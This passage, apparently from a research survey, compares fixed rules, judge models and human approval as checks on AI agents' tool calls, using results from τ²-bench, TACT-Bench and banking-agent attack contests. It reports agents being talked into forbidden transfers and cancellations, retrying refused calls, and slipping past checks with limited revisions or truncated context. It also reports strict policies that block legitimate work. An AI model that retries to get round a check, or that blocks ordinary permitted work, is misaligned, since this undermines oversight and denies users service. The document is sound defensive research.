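Too many approval requests can lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people approve requests out of habit. If 99 of 100 requests are harmless, someone who approves them all without reading will be right 99 times but will also allow the harmful one. The tests of NOMOS and JevAct can't show how common this is, because a language model plays the customer in both.

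Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 to a violation, 10 to a false block, and 1 to the attention a person gives each question. As before, *p* is the probability that the call breaks the rule.

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---:|
| Allow the call | 1,000*p* |
| Refuse the call | 10(1 − *p*) |
| Ask a person who always judges correctly | 1 |
| Ask a person who approves half of all violations | 1 + 500*p* |

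Asking the careful person is cheapest when *p* is between 0.1% and 90%, but asking the careless one is cheapest only between 0.2% and about 1.8%. Above 1.8%, refusing the call costs less than asking the careless person. A company that suspects its staff approve calls out of habit should therefore refuse more of the doubtful ones instead of asking more often.

A fixed rule can also reduce the number of questions put to the user without refusing legitimate actions. For example, the family-member rule in *AgentSpec* requires the user's approval for a transfer only when the recipient is not a family member. Asking only about actions that are hard to undo would have a similar effect.

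### More verdicts than yes and no

The systems differ in what they can do with a call they don't simply allow.

| Verdict | What happens to the call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | it runs | every system above |
| Deny | it doesn't run, and the agent receives a reason | NOMOS, Google's policies |
| Ask | it waits for a person | AgentSpec, RefineAct |
| Revise | the agent receives feedback and proposes another call | RefineAct, JevAct |
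| Substitute | the system runs a different action | AgentSpec |

Denying a call can have the same effect as asking for a revision. When NOMOS denies a call, its error message includes the relevant policy sentence, and the agent usually tries something else. RefineAct separates the two, because it can also reject the whole task. Substituting a different action needs the most care, because the system then carries out something that neither the user nor the agent chose.

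The number of revisions needs a limit, or an agent could keep proposing forbidden actions forever. JevAct allows two revisions of a change and then carries out the next proposal without checking it. After the second refusal, it tells the agent to speak to the customer instead of calling the tool again, but an agent that ignores this and proposes the same forbidden call a third time will succeed. That may be acceptable for improving an assistant's reliability, but it doesn't enforce the constraint. A check meant to prevent irreversible actions should end in a refusal or a question to a person.

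### When the check itself fails

A check that crashes, loses its connection or takes too long *fails open* if the call goes ahead anyway and *fails closed* if the call is blocked. In describing *Agentao*, a program that controls what agents can do on a user's computer, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) list failing closed among the protections against irreversible effects. Google's setup instructions likewise set `failOpen` to "false", so the gateway should block a response if it can't reach the judge.

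That setting helps only if the gateway tries to reach the judge. The company has to list the web addresses its agents use to contact their models, and a call through an unlisted address gets no verdict. The judge also doesn't support responses streamed piece by piece, and Google's guide lists "no verdict" as one possible result when an agent uses them. A company should test the connection with a call that the rules forbid, because a log with no violations could mean either that the agent behaves well or that nothing is checking it.

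Failing closed is not always safer. If an agent is trying to cancel a stolen access token, blocking the call gives the thief more time to use it. Failing open also does little harm when the agent is only reading a public price list. The company has to decide in advance which emergency actions may go ahead without a verdict, and keep that list short.

The person may also fail to reply. Silence shouldn't count as approval, so the request should expire after a set time and the payment should stay unsent. If the agent still needs the payment, it can ask again with up-to-date facts.

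### Dividing the decisions

Most designs use more than one kind of decider, and the important choice is whether a judge model may overrule a fixed rule. In Google's design, the judge can reject a call that the agent's permissions allow, but it can't grant a permission the agent lacks. JevAct similarly sends a call back whenever the code finds a violation, whatever the judge's answers. In both cases, if the judge wrongly approves a call, the other protections still apply.

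FORGE and ActGov, by contrast, use a model only to supply some of the facts and leave the verdict to fixed rules.

For the purchasing agent, rule A needs only arithmetic, so a judge would add cost and errors but no useful information. Rule B is harder because most emails to suppliers are probably harmless. If a judge could clear emails without a person, one misreading could disclose the contract. If the judge could only add refusals, staff would still have to approve every notice about a late delivery. The company could avoid both problems for routine messages with a template in which the agent fills in only an order number and a date. A fixed rule can check that the order exists and that the date matches the delivery record, so a person would only need to read the emails that don't fit the template.

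## How much harm do these checks prevent, and how much useful work do they block?

A company choosing among fixed rules, judge models and human approval needs to know how many harmful actions each option would stop and how much ordinary work it would block. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which the rules forbid 100, and a check refuses 95 of the forbidden actions and 99 of the permitted ones.

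| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Violations prevented | forbidden actions refused, out of all forbidden actions proposed | 95 of 100 |
| Violations missed | forbidden actions allowed, out of all forbidden actions proposed | 5 of 100 |
| False blocks | permitted actions refused, out of all permitted actions proposed | 99 of 9,900 |
| Task success | tasks completed correctly, with and without the check | unknown |
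| Added time | time per action or per task, with and without the check | unknown |

The check correctly allows or refuses almost 99% of the actions, but 99 of its 194 refusals are mistakes. The counts also don't show how many tasks the agent finished, which is usually what its users care about.

### Why rates per action mislead

If a check wrongly blocks 1% of permitted actions, independently of one another, a task of 50 permitted actions has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of encountering no false blocks. Raising that chance to 95% would require a false-block rate of about 0.1%. Likewise, if a check misses 1% of violations and an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through.

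A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same facts every time, so its errors are not independent. Its false blocks fall on a few kinds of task, which the agent may never be able to complete. In a small banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved payees blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% for both models tested. For at least one of those models, no attack had succeeded even without the list, so the list blocked useful work without preventing any harm.

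A stricter check usually prevents more violations but also wrongly blocks more actions, as in the tests of *ProbGuard*. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured this for a gateway with an adjustable risk threshold, using 1,093 adversarial requests and 555 requests that the gateway should have permitted.

| Threshold | Violations prevented | False blocks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
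| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

The gateway normally runs at a threshold of 75. If errors were independent, a false-block rate of 4.7% would mean that 91% of tasks with 50 permitted actions had at least one of those actions wrongly blocked.

The number of refusals is also a poor measure of the harm prevented. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked the tool calls of five Qwen models on τ²-bench against rules written in Lean. In two sets of runs, the check stopped 1,702 calls. Many of these were for tools that belonged to the customer and not the agent, and others repeated a call that the check had just refused. The researchers then applied the same rules to a third set of runs, recorded without the check, and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed the database. To measure the harm prevented, a study has to compare what happened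 with and without the check.

### When blocking raises task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that a check can raise an agent's task success, even though it only takes options away. They used the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed call, including calls that the airline's written policy forbids. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels any existing reservation, even if the customer has no right to cancel it. In 78% of the failed runs they observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

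The researchers wrote four short programs that read a proposed call's arguments and the current database before any change:

| Check | What it refuses |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | cancelling a reservation that is ineligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken |
| Baggage | charging the wrong price for bags, or removing bags against the policy |
| Passengers | changing the number of passengers |
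| Read first | changing a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session |

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If one of the programs crashes, the call goes ahead.

GPT-4o-mini attempted each task five times with the checks and five times without them. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 15 new attempts per task.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Without checks | With checks |
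|---|---:|---:|
| All tasks, first experiment | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| All tasks, repeat | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| The 26 tasks in which a check refused something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| The other 24 tasks | 46.7% | 51.7% |

The overall gain in the first experiment was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2), and the repeat experiment makes it unlikely that this was luck. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a check refused something, and the change in the other tasks could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, as the average probability that all five attempts at a task would succeed rose from 8% to 26%.

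Blocking can raise success because τ²-bench scores the final database. A forbidden cancellation makes the database wrong, so the run will usually fail. If a check blocks the cancellation, the agent can still explain the policy to the customer or find a permitted alternative. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. The check uses the record instead of the customer's claims, and all 16 attempts with checks succeeded, compared with at most 1 in 16 without them.

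This gain depends on tools that accept forbidden calls, rules that a program can check against the database, and an agent that often breaks those rules. The retail tools in τ²-bench already enforce many of their own rules, so the checks had little left to prevent. Success on the retail tasks fell from 40 to 37 of 64 attempts, largely because a faulty check blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a benchmark of general tool use, the checks never refused anything. Yu and colleagues also found that NOMOS raised success on airline tasks but not on retail ones.

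A correct refusal doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

The checks also differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each refused change with the benchmark's reference solution, and included a fifth check that they had left out of the main test. All 161 of the cancellation check's refusals were right, but only 2 of the baggage check's 42 were. Removing the cancellation check from the set of five lowered the success rate, while removing any one of the others raised it. These differences were only 2 to 6 points and may be partly due to chance, but they suggest that the cancellation check produced almost all of the benefit.

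GPT-5.2, a more capable model, also improved with the four checks, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers ran that experiment only once, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Results got worse on three tasks in which the checks intervened. The researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same 50 tasks, so success on new tasks might rise by less.

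Part of the benefit may come from the explanation that accompanies a refusal. Sankar and colleagues tested this across the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The success rate was 72.7% without a check, 68.9% when the agent was told only that its call had not run, and 70.9% when it was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint. The fall to 68.9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall to 70.9% could be. Their check had few runs to correct, since only 28 of the 1,390 unchecked runs contained a forbidden change that they could identify.

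### Why another study found no significant effect

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) reported a less favourable result from the same benchmark. Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both from 2025, on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. Each model attempted every task three times in each of four settings, for 2,160 runs in all.

Most of the study is about how to score such runs. Im compared the benchmark's own scoring with three other methods: a language model that judged the transcript, the same model judging with the policy document as well, and a simple program called the boundary evaluator, which compares whether the task required a database change with whether one occurred. The boundary evaluator works after the run and needs part of the answer key, so it can't block actions.

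GPT-4.1-mini, the main judge, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, but it agreed with the benchmark in only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs the benchmark marked as failed. Two people then labelled 120 runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent made a change it should have withheld.

| Scoring method | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
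|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The judges in this table read full transcripts. The policy made the newest judge stricter but not more accurate. The boundary evaluator did well on these 11 cases, but it missed 29 of the 53 runs in which people found a wrong decision about a change. In most of those, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. A company that relied on a judge to evaluate its checks could therefore miss many of the violations the checks were supposed to prevent.

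Im also tested whether checking changes before they happen reduces forbidden ones. A separate copy of GPT-4.1-mini read the policy and a shortened version of the conversation, then approved or rejected each proposed change. In one setting, the system recorded rejections but let the changes go ahead. In another, the agent revised a rejected change up to twice, and the last version went ahead even if the separate copy still rejected it. The strictest setting allowed the same revisions but blocked the change if the last version was also rejected.

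Without a check, the agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. Im compared these runs with matching runs in the strictest setting. For GPT-4.1 on airline tasks, 9 pairs had a forbidden change only without the check and 9 only with it. For GPT-4.1-mini, the numbers were 11 and 4, a difference that could be due to chance. On retail tasks, there were 17 pairs in which GPT-4.1 correctly made or withheld a change only without the check, and 4 in which it did so only with the check. This difference was also not statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons.

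The recorded runs suggest that the verifier did so poorly because it saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, the order's status came at character 950 of a tool result. The verifier rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the system ended the conversation. In another run, the shortened conversation left out the step in which the customer had proved their identity. The limit cut off 59.4% of the retail tool results and 27.5% of the airline ones. Im did not repair the verifier and repeat the test, so nobody knows how much of the overall result this fault explains.

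| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| What decides | hand-written programs | a small language model |
| Facts it uses | the call and the full database | the policy and a shortened conversation |
| Airline runs per model and setting | 250, then 750 for GPT-4o-mini | 150 |
| Main outcome | whether the final database is correct | whether the agent makes or withholds a change correctly |
| Airline result | success rises by 12.4 points | no significant effect |
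| Retail result | no gain | no significant effect |

An accurate rule can help even where a verifier with incomplete facts may not, so the two results are compatible. Im's sample was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For GPT-4.1-mini on airline tasks, forbidden changes fell by 7 in 150 runs with the check, a drop of almost 5 percentage points that would be valuable if real. Both studies found little to prevent in retail, where a check's errors can easily outweigh its benefit.

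Run-to-run variation is another reason to distrust small differences. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested another check on the airline tasks and found 10 pairs of runs in which the agent succeeded without the check and failed with it. In 6 of those pairs, the check had refused nothing.

Running both kinds of check on the same tasks gives a fairer comparison. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models and simulated customers who tried to persuade the agent to give them something that a shop's policy forbids. Each attack was paired with one or more related, legitimate requests. An agent that explicitly refuses the attack and handles the conversation safely earns credit in proportion to its success on those requests, so an agent that refuses everything earns nothing.

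| Average over six models | No check | Fixed rules | Model as verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures under attack | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Paired score | 54.7% | 63.3% | 56.8% |

The two checks reduced failures by similar amounts, but the fixed rules preserved much more legitimate work. A run counted as a failure if the agent did something forbidden or withheld something the customer was entitled to. Nearly a third of the attacked runs still failed with either check.

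### A policy that refuses every payment

A test from March 2026 seems to show a far larger effect. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. A program checked each proposed transfer against a written policy before it could go through. Attackers succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one.

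The figures are correct, since 588 of 788 attempts succeeded under the permissive policy. But the figures compare two policies and don't show what the agent would have done without a check. The permissive policy allowed payments to anyone, up to a high limit. Under it, the check allowed 581 of the 586 attempts that reached it, as intended. The other seven successes date from before the check was fully connected. The restrictive policy had "zero capabilities, $0 limit", so it refused every payment, regardless of who requested it or why.

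The strict policy is therefore enough to explain the zero. Removing the payment tool would have had the same effect, and an agent under this policy could not have paid any legitimate invoices. The check did keep working when attackers had persuaded the model. Participants chose which policy to attack, so the two groups may have differed. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check.

In September, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) described the zero under this policy as "structural rather than empirical" and reported a better comparison. The study replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. Under the three policies that allowed payments to some recipients but not others, 68,970 matched pairs of runs produced 105 forbidden transfers without the check and none with it. Across all runs with the check, 25,370 included a successful payment, so the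 check did not get its result by blocking all payments.

This is good evidence that a list of approved recipients works if every payment has to pass through the check. But the harm prevented was small, because the models made a forbidden transfer in only about 0.15% of the matched runs without the check. The attacks were also far from independent, since 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers in the full set of runs without the check came from attacks in a single contest session. The study can't measure false blocks because every request came from an attacker. An approved recipient also doesn't prove that a payment was justified, since an attacker may have invented the reason for it.

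Sankar and colleagues measured how much ordinary work a strict policy blocks. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, they let agents read certain records but did not let them change anything.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

In the telecom tasks, which rarely require a change, the agents completed about 75% of ordinary tasks in both conditions, while successful attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A read-only policy therefore barely limits an agent that only looks things up, but it is of little use for one that has to pay suppliers. A strict policy can also leave no permitted way to complete a task, so *Permission Denied* (2026) looks for a solution that complies with the strictest policy before interpreting an agent's failures.

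Such a check usually adds little time. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers and 174 milliseconds on a local machine, where each check started a new program. In the later study, a typical run took between 8 and 67 seconds, depending on the model, and the check made no noticeable difference to that time. A refusal can add much more time if the agent has to contact a customer and try again.

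### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests reveal little about changes that happen while the agent is working. Even *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents in "dynamic stateful environments", uses no real-time events. A check that reads a shared account's balance and then pays in a separate step could get a perfect score on such a benchmark, yet still overdraw the account if another payment goes out between the two steps. *EnvOS* (2026) is an exception because it changes the environment between an agent's own check and the action that relies on it, but it measures the agent's behavior rather than how well a separate check works.

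Benchmarks rarely account for whether damage can be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the benchmarks it covers count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task, even if nobody could later trace and repair it. A simple violation rate has a similar weakness because it counts every violation equally. If a check stops 99 wrong baggage charges but misses the deletion of one production database, it has prevented 99% of the violations but very little of the harm.

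Rules that nobody has written down are even harder to test. In *TACT-Bench*, the policy explicitly forbids everything the attackers want, which makes the scoring fair but leaves out dangers that a policy's author didn't foresee. When Palumbo and colleagues examined the attacks that had succeeded against FORGE across all their test runs, they found three hotel bookings that went through because no rule covered the hotel's price or rating. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* reports the same problem with travel tasks. Its gateway blocked 99% of the testable banking attacks but only 66% of the travel ones, which included requests to add a calendar event or review a hotel. Neither action sent anything to an unfamiliar destination, and the rules didn't examine the content.

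Some harm involves no tool call. In the customer-service and travel parts of DTap, attacks that needed only a harmful reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the check, compared with 41.0% without it.

Few of these tests show what an agent does when a refused action is possible by another route. Agents do try again after a refusal. When Uchibeke replayed the attacks under the policy that allowed no payments, agents made 9,385 refused calls in 4,960 runs with a payment request. Explaining the refusal reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 in tests by Sankar and colleagues. Uchibeke's agents had only one tool for moving money, so a check on that tool could cover every route, whereas real systems often offer several ways to achieve the same effect. A realistic test would include several routes and count a violation whenever the forbidden effect occurs, even if the check correctly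 refused the agent's first attempt.
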